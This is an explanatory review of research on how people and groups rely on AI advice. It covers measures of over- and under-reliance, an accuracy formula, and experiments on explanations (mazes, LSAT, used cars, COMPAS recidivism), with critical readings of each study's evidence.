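# How explanations affect groups that decide with AI advice

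## How reliance on AI advice is measured, for one person and for a group

In medicine, lending, hiring and criminal justice, AI systems now recommend answers while people make the final decision, often in groups. Suppose three claims handlers at an insurance company must decide whether a claim is fraudulent. They read the file, see that an AI system has marked the claim as fraudulent, discuss it and give one verdict. They may follow the AI when it is wrong, or talk themselves out of following it when it is right. Researchers who study human-AI decision-making measure how often each error happens and look for ways to reduce both.

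The AI advice is the answer the system recommends. An explanation is anything shown to the handlers with the advice that gives a reason for it. Feature importance marks the parts of the case that most affected the advice, such as the date of the policy or certain words in the claimant's letter. An explanation by example shows similar earlier cases and their outcomes. A counterfactual describes a change that would have reversed the advice. For example, the system would have called the claim genuine if the customer had bought the policy a year earlier. A written rationale is an argument for the advice in ordinary sentences, such as a language model produces when someone asks it for reasons.

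### What the two kinds of mistake cost

Over-reliance (o) is the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the final decision follows that advice. Under-reliance (u) is the share of cases with correct AI advice in which the final decision rejects it. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so that o and u are both zero. These definitions work for any number of people. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, used both measures for people working alone and for groups of three, counting each group's agreed answer as one decision.

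Together with the AI accuracy, a, which is the share of cases in which the advice is correct, o and u fix how often the final decision is right. In a task with two options people can end up right by accepting correct advice or by rejecting wrong advice, since only the right answer then remains. Hence:

final accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

In an invented example, an AI advises handlers on 100 claims and is right on 80. The handlers reject a fifth of the correct advice, so u = 0.2, and follow half of the wrong advice, so o = 0.5. They accept 64 correct recommendations and overturn 10 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 0.74. If some change, perhaps a better explanation, lowers o to 0.3, they overturn 14 wrong recommendations and accuracy rises to 0.78. Even after this large fall in over-reliance, the company would get more verdicts right by letting the AI decide alone, since the AI's accuracy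 is 0.80.

The handlers do worse than the AI because they reject 16 correct recommendations and only 14 wrong ones. To beat the AI, a group has to reject more wrong recommendations than correct ones, which requires (1 − a)(1 − o) > au. Since the handlers reject a fifth of the correct advice (u = 0.2), they would have to accept less than a fifth of the wrong advice (o < 0.2). If the AI were right on 90 of the 100 claims, rejecting a fifth of its correct advice would introduce 18 errors, and there would be only 10 wrong recommendations to reject. An explanation that reduced only over-reliance could not then make the group more accurate than the AI.

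If the AI's accuracy is a, each percentage point of under-reliance lowers decision accuracy by 0.01a, and each point of over-reliance lowers it by 0.01(1 − a). A point of under-reliance therefore lowers accuracy four times as much as a point of over-reliance when a = 0.8, nine times as much when a = 0.9, and nineteen times as much when a = 0.95. This comparison treats all errors as equally bad, which a company especially worried about false accusations of fraud would not do.

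Some AI systems already far outperform the professionals they might advise. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, says the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and internet search. The doctors were generalists, and a hospital would normally pass such cases to specialists or to a team. The figures also give only the system's accuracy, a. They don't measure how often doctors would reject its correct diagnoses, and with an AI this accurate, most of the possible loss would come from those rejections.

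The two-option formula also doesn't fit diagnosis, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one among many. If people reach the right answer in only a share c of the cases where they reject wrong advice, the second term becomes (1 − a)(1 − o)c. With c = 0.5, the handlers' improvement from o = 0.5 to o = 0.3 would raise accuracy from 0.69 to 0.71, half the gain in the two-option task. Reporting only how often people rejected wrong advice will therefore overstate the benefit. *Guidance Source Matters* (2025), a study of advice in data analysis, lists a measure that accounts for this by counting how often people depart from a wrong recommendation and are still wrong.

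### Agreement with the final answer

A researcher can compute o and u from the advice, the final decision and the correct answer, without knowing what people thought beforehand. This makes these measures easy to use with groups, but it also leaves two gaps.

People can become more accurate just by following more advice of every kind. If the advice is right 80% of the time (a = 0.8) and people who cannot tell good advice from bad follow 70% of it, their accuracy is 0.62. If something persuades them to follow 90%, their accuracy rises to 0.74, though they are no better at spotting errors. For this reason, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warned against judging explanations by accuracy alone. A combined score for appropriate reliance can also rise without people getting better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written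 explanations raised that score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about equally often without explanations (40.0%) and with them (37.7%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them separate correct advice from incorrect. Reporting o and u separately, and considering both, avoids this problem.

The other gap is harder to close because we cannot tell from final answers whether the advice made any difference. If a handler calls a genuine claim fraudulent after the AI has done so, the AI may have misled the handler, or the handler may already have thought the claim was fraudulent.

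### Change from a first answer

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by borrowing a procedure from research on human advisers. A person answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. They then compute two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice correct, the share in which the person ends up with the correct answer.
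- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person ends up with the correct answer.

Both ratios have a maximum of 1. A handler who receives 20 wrong recommendations and ends up agreeing with 10 of them has o = 0.5. If the handler had made those same 10 mistakes before seeing the advice, and was right on the other 10, relative self-reliance is 10/10 = 1 and the advice led to no new mistakes. If the handler had been right on all 20 at first, relative self-reliance is 10/20 = 0.5 and the advice led to 10 mistakes.

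The eight possible sequences of first answer, advice and final answer show where the two approaches differ. The classification follows *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Judged by the final answer | Judged by change from the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | left out |
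| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | left out |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | lowers relative AI reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | raises relative AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | lowers relative self-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | raises relative self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | left out |
| right | right | right | appropriate | left out |

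Of those 22 experiments, 13 reported over-reliance, 8 under-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance, and 9 relative self-reliance. It is odd that so few reported under-reliance, since it is the more harmful error whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

The two ratios still need careful interpretation, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw advice without explanations had a relative self-reliance of 72%, meaning that they kept a correct first answer 72% of the time when the advice was wrong. Their relative AI reliance was 30%, so they also kept a wrong first answer 70% of the time when the advice was correct. They seem to have kept their first answer at nearly the same rate whether it was right or wrong, although Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

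The choice of reviews also affects how much each kind of mistake counts. The AI in that experiment classified about 86% of reviews correctly, but the experimenters picked reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, which gave them enough errors to study. The two kinds of mistake count equally at a = 0.5, but under-reliance counts about six times as much as over-reliance at a = 0.86. Putting another setting's AI accuracy into the formula gives only an approximation, because people tend to follow a reliable system more readily than an unreliable one, so o and u would probably change as well.

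Asking people for a first answer may alter their second, because they can anchor on what they have already said, as Schoeffer and colleagues pointed out. In many workplaces, nobody records an independent judgement before the AI's answer appears. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used the two-step procedure. Reliance rates from such experiments may not carry over to workplaces where the advice is on screen from the start.

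The ratios also leave out cases that matter for groups. They exclude any case in which a person and the AI start with the same answer, because no one can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. That makes sense for an individual, but three handlers may all begin with the AI's wrong answer and then find the mistake by talking. Schemmer and colleagues regard such a recovery as collaboration, which they did not set out to measure, but it is one of the main benefits a group could offer.

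Measuring a group's reliance also requires choosing whose first answer to use. For example, two handlers privately think a claim is genuine, a third thinks it is fraudulent, the AI wrongly advises that it is fraudulent, and the group decides it is fraudulent. Measured from the majority's first answer, the group gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But the third handler was arguing for the same verdict and might have persuaded the others without the AI. To separate the two influences, an experimenter would need similar groups that discuss the same cases without advice. On the cases they used to compare groups with individuals, Chiang and colleagues recorded no answers before the advice, so their figures measure agreement with the AI's advice.

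### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Both approaches score a decision by its outcome, which can be unfair. If nothing in a case reveals the AI's error, people who are less accurate than the AI do best by always following it, which makes their o equal to 1.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that the usual definition can lead to contradictions. In an invented example, an AI is right on 70 of 100 cases, and people follow 24 of its 30 wrong recommendations and reject 7 of its 70 correct ones. Over-reliance accounts for 24 of their 31 errors, so they appear to follow the AI too much. But they get 69 cases right, and they would have got 70 right by always following the AI, so they also appear to follow it too little.

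Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that someone takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and compare it with the level of an ideally rational decision-maker who must choose between the same two answers. People score lower than this ideal partly because they follow the AI too often or too seldom, which is called reliance loss. The rest of the shortfall is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI at a given rate but in the wrong cases. The two losses need different remedies. Accuracy figures may be enough for someone who misjudges how good the AI is, but someone who knows its accuracy and still picks the wrong cases needs help weighing the case at hand, which an explanation might provide. This method, too, requires people's own answers from before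 they see the advice.

### Groups before AI

Psychologists were comparing groups with individuals long before AI gave advice, and their results are mixed. In some studies, groups did better than their best member, which Chiang and colleagues call a process gain in their survey of this work. Others found process loss, where working together makes a group achieve less than its members could have. Gains occur when members catch one another's errors and blind spots. Losses can come from conformity, as when a handler who has noticed a mistake sees the other two agree and keeps quiet. They can also come from unshared information. If each handler knows a different fact that suggests a claim is genuine, and all three know the one fact that suggests fraud, they may discuss only the fact they share.

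Researchers therefore cannot infer a group's over-reliance and under-reliance from the rates of its individual members. In their review *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) report that a group's general ability across tasks correlates with how sensitive its members are to one another and how evenly they share the talking. It does not correlate strongly with the members' average intelligence or with that of the most intelligent member. Diversity of background and outlook helps some groups and harms others, and researchers disagree about which kinds help and which harm. In a group discussion, AI advice is information that every member has seen, so the group can easily settle on it.

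## What explanations do when one person decides alone

Most experiments on explanations test people one at a time, and their results are the baseline for judging what a group adds. A claims handler working alone has no colleague to point out a mistake in the AI's advice. Researchers hoped that explanations could partly make up for this. The handler would become suspicious of a recommendation if the reason given for it was poor and accept it if the reason was good, which would reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance.

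Early experiments seemed to support this hope, because people often became more accurate when they saw explanations. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reviewed those experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that the AI alone would have been more accurate still. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI that explained its answers, while the AI itself was right 87.0% of the time. Explanations could have produced such a gain just by making people follow the AI more often.

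Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's classification. For the LSAT, it was a written argument for an answer. People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

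A pilot study with the beer reviews suggests one reason. Over-reliance rose when the highlighting marked only the words that supported the AI's answer, and rose less when a second colour marked the words that contradicted it. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people who saw only the supporting words highlighted stopped reading before they reached the evidence against the AI's answer.

### The maze experiments

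Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed a different reason, which was that checking an explanation in the earlier experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who must read the whole review to judge whether the highlighted words are representative saves no effort. To test this, they ran five studies with 731 people on a task in which they could vary both the effort of doing the task and the effort of checking the explanation.

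Participants saw a maze with four exits and had to find the one reachable from the start. Mazes were 10×10 squares (easy), 25×25 (medium) or 50×50 (hard). A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. The main explanation was a highlighted line along the AI's route. The line went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong and was a valid path otherwise, so a person could check the advice by following the line without searching the rest of the maze.

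The first study compared 170 people who saw only the advice with 170 who also saw the line. Half of each group worked on easy and medium mazes and the other half on hard ones. The line clearly reduced over-reliance only in the hard mazes. In the second study, 170 new participants read the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They followed wrong advice about as often as people who had no explanation, so having an explanation was not enough to reduce over-reliance.

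In a fourth study, 114 people earned one cent for each hard maze they solved in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They followed wrong advice less often when the payment was 50 cents.

The table gives the main effects. The estimates appear to be log-odds, though Vasconcelos and colleagues don't state the scale, and the last column converts them to odds ratios on that assumption. An odds ratio of 5.7 means the odds of following wrong advice were 5.7 times as high in the first condition as in the second. If people who saw only the advice followed wrong advice half the time, the highlighted line would cut that to about 15%.

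| First condition compared with second | Mazes | Estimate (95% interval) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only, medium mazes compared with easy | easy, medium | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | 53 |
| Advice only compared with highlighted line | easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 1.2 |
| Advice only compared with highlighted line | medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 2.5 |
| Advice only compared with highlighted line | hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 5.7 |
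| Written directions compared with highlighted line | medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 5.1 |
| Written directions compared with highlighted line | hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 5.1 |
| One-cent bonus compared with 50-cent bonus | hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 2.5 |
| Advice only compared with highlighted line, with bonuses | hard | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 11.8 |

The third, exploratory study made the AI's errors easier to notice. In one version the line stopped where it hit a wall, and in another it turned blue after that point. Nobody who saw the blue line followed wrong advice. However, only 15 people saw it, each received about three wrong recommendations, and the comparison groups came from the earlier studies. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that some over-reliance is unavoidable.

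In the last study, 76 participants chose repeatedly between a maze with only the AI's advice, for 100 credits, and a maze with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. The experimenters adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find how much participants would give up for the explanation. Participants gave up about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted line than for written directions. They valued explanations more when explanations saved them more work, although the sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth ten cents at most.

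### Weighing the effort of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking the advice against what a correct answer is worth to them. A simple inequality captures the idea. Let B be the value of a correct answer, a the AI's accuracy as the person sees it, and k the effort of checking, in the same units as B. Someone who always follows the AI can expect aB. Someone who checks, and always finds the right answer that way, gets B − k. Checking pays when:

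(1 − a)B > k

If an AI is right 80% of the time, checking its answer is worth an average of 0.2 cents per maze when the bonus is one cent, and 10 cents when the bonus is 50 cents. An explanation helps by reducing the work of checking. The highlighted line made checking much easier in a hard maze. There was less work to save in an easy maze, where people could find the exit quickly anyway. The written directions saved little work because they were so tedious to follow.

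The evidence that difficulty matters is weaker than it looks. Vasconcelos and colleagues count the easy mazes as a confirmed case of no difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect larger than the one they found in the hard mazes. They report no direct test of whether the highlighted line helped more in hard mazes than in easy ones. The evidence for a difference between the highlighted line and the written directions is stronger, because that interval excludes zero at both levels of difficulty.

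The researchers had also tested the idea in two earlier studies with a different task. People answered questions about either one or five paragraphs of Wikipedia, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped early. They later reasoned that five paragraphs had not been hard enough, since many participants reported skimming for keywords. They may well be right, but this kind of account is difficult to refute if researchers decide whether a task was hard only after the experiment.

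The mazes were also an unusually favourable case, because every wrong recommendation came with visible proof of the error, which a handler rarely gets. If the rationale is that the claimant bought the policy three weeks before the fire, the handler can confirm the date in the file and still not know whether the claim is fraudulent. The highlighted line in the mazes is a checkable explanation, one that lets a person test the advice with less effort than solving the case alone, but most explanations in more recent experiments are not checkable in this sense.

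### Explanations that are hard to check

One of these experiments used a task much like the handlers'. Researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington asked 228 experienced evaluators to screen nearly 50 submissions to a challenge run by MIT Solve, the university's social innovation programme. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, evaluators worked either without AI, with a language model's recommendation to pass or reject a submission, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. The judgments of four human experts served as the correct answers.

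iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the AI's recommendation alone improved evaluators' decisions. Adding a rationale made evaluators follow the AI more often, including when it was wrong, and did not improve their decisions. This would be expected if the rationale did not make the recommendation easier to check. Evaluators cannot check whether a submission is promising the way they could check for a wall in the maze. The "correct" answers were also expert opinions, so some of the AI's apparent errors may have been defensible judgments.

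Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations of varying persuasiveness increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and average accuracy did not improve. People given persuasive explanations took longer to answer, and fewer of them were more accurate than the AI, compared with people given neutral explanations or none.

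In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions and paid them for correct ones. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects were the same however accurate the AI was, explanations would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 52% of the time. With an AI that was right in 80% of cases, explanations would raise the students' overall accuracy by about 2.5 points, though the students would still be less accurate when the AI was wrong.

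Explanations had a more favourable effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Its 240 participants, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. They saw photographs, technical details and advice from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right on 12 of the 16. Three independent car experts determined the correct answers. Adding a short written explanation reduced under-reliance, the share of correct advice that people did not follow, from 30.1% to 25.4%. Over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people followed, rose by 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

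Accuracy rose by roughly 3 percentage points because people followed the AI more. Three quarters of its advice was correct, so by the accuracy formula, the fall in under-reliance added about 3.5 points and the slight rise in over-reliance subtracted about 0.6. Even with the fullest information, people were right only 66.9% of the time, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

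In the same experiment, some participants also saw another kind of explanation, which consisted of two separate assessments by the model, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. The experimenters chose the cars so that the AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore didn't make the advice more likely to be right, but people treated it as if it did. Showing the assessments cut under-reliance from 29.2% to 20.0% and raised over-reliance from 62.5% to 75.0% when they agreed, but changed almost nothing when they disagreed.

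### Trust and responsibility

Explanations that are hard to check fail to reduce over-reliance because checking them takes effort, but that effort does not explain why people given such an explanation follow the AI more often than people given none. The explanation might make the AI seem more accurate, which would raise a in the inequality, or make a correct answer matter less to the person, which would lower B. The maze experiments could not show much about either possibility because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed anything they expected to affect trust.

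In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for both effects. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and recorded whether people changed their first answer after seeing the AI's. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's estimate. The AI was normally 98% accurate, so the experimenters altered some of its input data to make half of its advice wrong.

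They then counted harmful switches, in which a person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and asked participants how they saw the AI. Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible for the result, those who found its reasoning more transparent tended to make fewer harmful switches. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and to assign it more of the responsibility, both of which went with more harmful switches. The estimates were −0.255 for the direct path, +0.211 for the path through trust and +0.217 for the path through responsibility. These add up to +0.173, so greater transparency went with slightly more harmful switches overall.

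This pattern fits the inequality well. A handler who understands the AI's reasoning can check it with less effort. But if the handler also comes to think that the AI is nearly always right, or that the company will blame the AI for a bad verdict, checking no longer seems worth the effort.

The study is much weaker evidence that explanations caused any of this. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, but they measured perceived transparency only by questionnaire, and the explanations raised it modestly. Seeing an explanation correlated at 0.105 with harmful switches and at 0.039 with helpful ones. With 200 people, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the task, so some may have rated the AI as competent because they had just followed it.

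### When a written rationale reduces both mistakes

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that written explanations helped little on one task and a great deal on another. The first task was RAVEN matrices, visual puzzles in which a person works out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one study, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% with the explanation, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

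Explanations don't always distort confidence this way. DHInsights reported on a study in which explanations written by a language model didn't significantly improve physicians' accuracy, but did make their confidence better match whether they were right. Physicians may know enough to notice a weak medical explanation, while few people have any practice judging a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle.

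Cohen and colleagues then gave ten hard puzzles to each of 100 people, in five groups of 20. People without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups that saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, whatever else they were shown. When the AI was wrong, people who read a written rationale found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability the AI gave to each option. The gap is large, but each group saw only 80 wrong recommendations in total, and the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

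Cohen and colleagues made stronger claims about this gap in the abstract of an earlier version. They described a "Persuasion Paradox" and wrote that explanations substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. They also reported significantly better results from showing probabilities, and from a policy that automatically accepted the AI's answer when the AI was confident. In the revised version, they report no significant difference between the kinds of support, and they present the automatic policy as a calculation from one group's answers, since no participants worked under it. The puzzle results therefore show that explanations failed to help, but do not settle whether they did harm.

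For the second task, 80 people in four groups answered ten LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed correct advice | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Rationale by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Rationale by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
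| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's rationale cut under-reliance from 37.5% to 10.8%. It probably reduced over-reliance too, from at most 72.5% to at most 52.5%. The reduction is uncertain because the figures don't separate people who accepted the AI's wrong answer from those who rejected it and chose another wrong one. The group that read the rationale was the only one more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time.

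The contrast may arise because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument about it. The reader can compare each step of the rationale with a short passage and may notice where a step doesn't follow. A verbal explanation of a visual puzzle is more like the written directions in the maze, because the reader has to match every phrase to a shape. This reasoning fits the cost-benefit account, but Cohen and colleagues did not set out to test it. Vasconcelos and colleagues had cited the LSAT explanations used by Bansal and colleagues as an example of ones that were too hard to use. When Cohen and colleagues reused expert rationales from that earlier work, the rationales again helped only a little, so the wording of a rationale may matter as much as the task.

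There are also reasons to wait for a replication. Each group had only 20 people. No group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so the group that saw the AI's rationale may simply have been better at such questions. The paper gives identical test statistics for the differences in accuracy and in recovery from wrong advice, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

A written rationale is most likely to help a handler who decides alone by leading them to reject correct advice less often. An explanation seems to reduce how often they follow wrong advice only if it makes the error easy to spot, as the line did in the hard mazes. The LSAT experiment is a rare case where an explanation may have reduced both errors. If an AI is right on 90% of two-option cases, a fall of only 4.7 points in under-reliance, as in the used-car experiment, raises accuracy as much as a 42-point fall in over-reliance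 would.

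## Groups without explanations: the recidivism experiment

People who see an AI's recommendation without a reason can look for reasons themselves, and in a group they can compare what they find. For example, one of three claims handlers may point out a date in the file that the others overlooked. In a 2023 experiment, Chiang and colleagues tested whether groups use AI advice without explanations better than individuals do. Participants predicted recidivism, meaning whether a person charged with a crime would commit another.

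Participants read short profiles of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each profile listed eight details, including the defendant's age, race, current charge and number of earlier crimes. It appeared next to a prediction by COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used to estimate this risk. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10, and the researchers presented any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. Participants saw only that prediction, with no explanation.

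The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for short online tasks. Everyone first judged eight defendants without AI. In a second session, 326 of them practised on eight more with COMPAS's predictions and learned the true outcome after each one. COMPAS was right about five of the eight (62.5%), and the average participant was right 63.1% of the time, so participants had good reason to think COMPAS was no better than they were. They then judged six more defendants without feedback, either alone or in a group, and earned 40 cents for each correct prediction.

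Group members talked in an online chat, where each appeared as an animal. A group could move on only when everyone in it had chosen the same answer. All groups started with three people, but many lost a member. The final data came from 93 individuals and 92 groups, 49 with three members and 43 with two.

### More reliance, similar accuracy

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all cases | 60% | 73% |
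| Under-reliance (rejected correct advice) | 37% | 24% |
| Over-reliance (followed wrong advice) | 53% | 68% |
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.009 and p = 0.010). The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

The accuracy formula, a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o), shows why so large a change in behaviour made so little difference. COMPAS was right about 17 of the 30 defendants from whom the researchers drew the test cases, so a = 0.567:

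- Individuals: 0.567 × 0.63 + 0.433 × 0.47 = 0.561
- Groups: 0.567 × 0.76 + 0.433 × 0.32 = 0.569

These results differ slightly from the reported accuracies because each person or group saw only six of the 30 defendants. The fall in under-reliance added 7.4 percentage points to accuracy, and the rise in over-reliance took away 6.5.

The two effects nearly cancelled because COMPAS was right only slightly more than half the time. With the same rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, groups would be more accurate than individuals whenever the AI was right more than about 54% of the time. They would be ahead by about 10 points if it were right 90% of the time, and behind by about 4 if it were right 40% of the time. The finding that groups were no more accurate than individuals therefore depends heavily on the choice of AI.

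Groups don't seem to have been better than individuals at telling good advice from bad. Individuals followed 63% of the correct advice and 53% of the wrong advice, a gap of 10 points. Groups followed 76% and 68%, a gap of 8 points. In Guo and colleagues' terms, discussion raised the level of reliance without improving discrimination. Chiang and colleagues argue that groups followed the AI selectively rather than blindly, but these figures provide little evidence of that.

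The AI's advice was also worse than its accuracy suggests. Its reported error rates imply that 18 of the 30 defendants did not reoffend, so always answering "will not reoffend" would have been right 60% of the time, more often than COMPAS, the individuals or the groups were.

The advice clearly influenced people. In a pilot study, people who judged the same defendants without AI agreed with COMPAS's predictions, which they had not seen, only 42.3% of the time and were right 47.5% of the time. But no groups judged the defendants without AI, so the experiment cannot separate reliance on the advice from the effect of discussion, which alone might have moved groups towards COMPAS's answers.

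### How the advice entered the discussion

The chat logs suggest several ways a group could come to follow the AI more than its members would alone. Many discussions began with the AI's answer. One member opened with "I agree with the machine prediction", and another summed up a case as "one prior, could go either way. machine says will". The first answer people hear can act as an anchor, meaning that they adjust too little from it.

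Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because individuals also saw the advice before they decided. As Chiang and colleagues point out, a group could strengthen anchoring if it affects all the members, or weaken it if someone disagrees. The software may have strengthened it, because each group's chat opened with an automatic message that repeated COMPAS's prediction, and individuals had no chat. Some members then posted the prediction again, which may have put pressure on others to agree with it.

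Members also used the AI's answer to support views they were already arguing for. One wrote that a defendant would not reoffend because she had been "squeaky clean for 42 years", and added that the machine agreed. The member had seen the AI's answer before writing, so it may have helped form the view it was used to support, although it looks like a second opinion to the rest of the group.

When members could not agree, they sometimes used the AI's answer as a tiebreaker. In one group of three, a member thought a man charged with stealing a car might reoffend. Another said he would not. The third replied "Okay, that's true" and then wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member agreed to go along with the others. The whole discussion took seven short messages, and nobody asked whether the machine was likely to be right about this man.

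Other groups did argue against the AI's advice. In the chat that began "could go either way", a second member objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first had been as a juvenile. The other two immediately agreed with the objection. Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups accept the advice when their members hold weak and conflicting views, and reject it when one member has a strong objection. They did not count how often either happened, so the chats are only examples of this idea and do not test it.

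A rough calculation suggests that majority voting alone would not explain how often the groups followed the AI. People deciding alone followed it 63% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. If three people with those same rates judged independently and then voted, the majority would follow 69% of correct advice and 54% of wrong advice. The real groups followed much more of both.

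Suppose that two such people adopt the AI's answer whenever they disagree. They reject the advice only if both would have rejected it alone, so they follow 1 − 0.37² = 86% of correct advice and 1 − 0.47² = 78% of wrong advice. If the 49 groups of three voted and the 43 pairs used the AI as a tiebreaker, groups overall would follow 77% of correct advice and 65% of wrong advice. The groups actually followed 76% of correct advice and 68% of wrong advice.

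The close match may be a coincidence, because members who talk to each other don't judge independently, and some of the pairs had three members for their first few cases. But the calculation shows that tiebreaking could produce most of the extra reliance even if no member trusted the AI more than someone deciding alone did. It also predicts that pairs followed the AI more often than groups of three, but the main results can't confirm this because they combine the two sizes.

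Using an AI as a tiebreaker can be reasonable if the handlers judge a claim before they see the advice, because the AI's answer is then a separate vote and may add information. But in the recidivism experiment the answer could count twice, once when it influenced each member's view and again when the members disagreed. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that collecting human and AI judgments independently and then combining them improves accuracy. Its data include predictions by members of the public about whether offenders would be rearrested, along with predictions by an algorithm that was right in 67% of the selected cases.

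### Confidence, credit and understanding

After each prediction, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Individuals were much less confident when they disagreed with the AI, but group members were not. When groups correctly overturned wrong advice, their members' confidence averaged 4.09, compared with 3.81 for individuals (p = 0.047). Chiang and colleagues consider this desirable because people should be confident when they are right.

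However, groups showed no similar loss of confidence when they rejected correct advice, so a manager could not tell from a group's confidence whether it had been right to overrule the AI. Groups also overturned wrong advice less often than individuals did (32% of cases versus 47%). They may have overruled the AI mainly when a member felt sure, which would raise their average confidence without making them better judges of their own accuracy.

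At the end of the session, participants learned the true outcomes and divided the credit for each correct prediction among themselves, the AI and any teammates. Individuals gave the AI about 45% of the credit, and group members gave it about 32%. Chiang and colleagues divided each figure by an equal share, which is a half for an individual and a third for a group member. This gave 0.89 for individuals and 0.96 for groups, so they report that group members gave the AI more credit, even though its percentage was lower.

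Participants divided the blame for wrong predictions in the same way, and here individuals and groups did not differ reliably. This is weak evidence against the idea that groups followed the AI because they could blame it for mistakes. It is weak because participants assigned the blame after they knew the outcome, and they may have thought differently while deciding.

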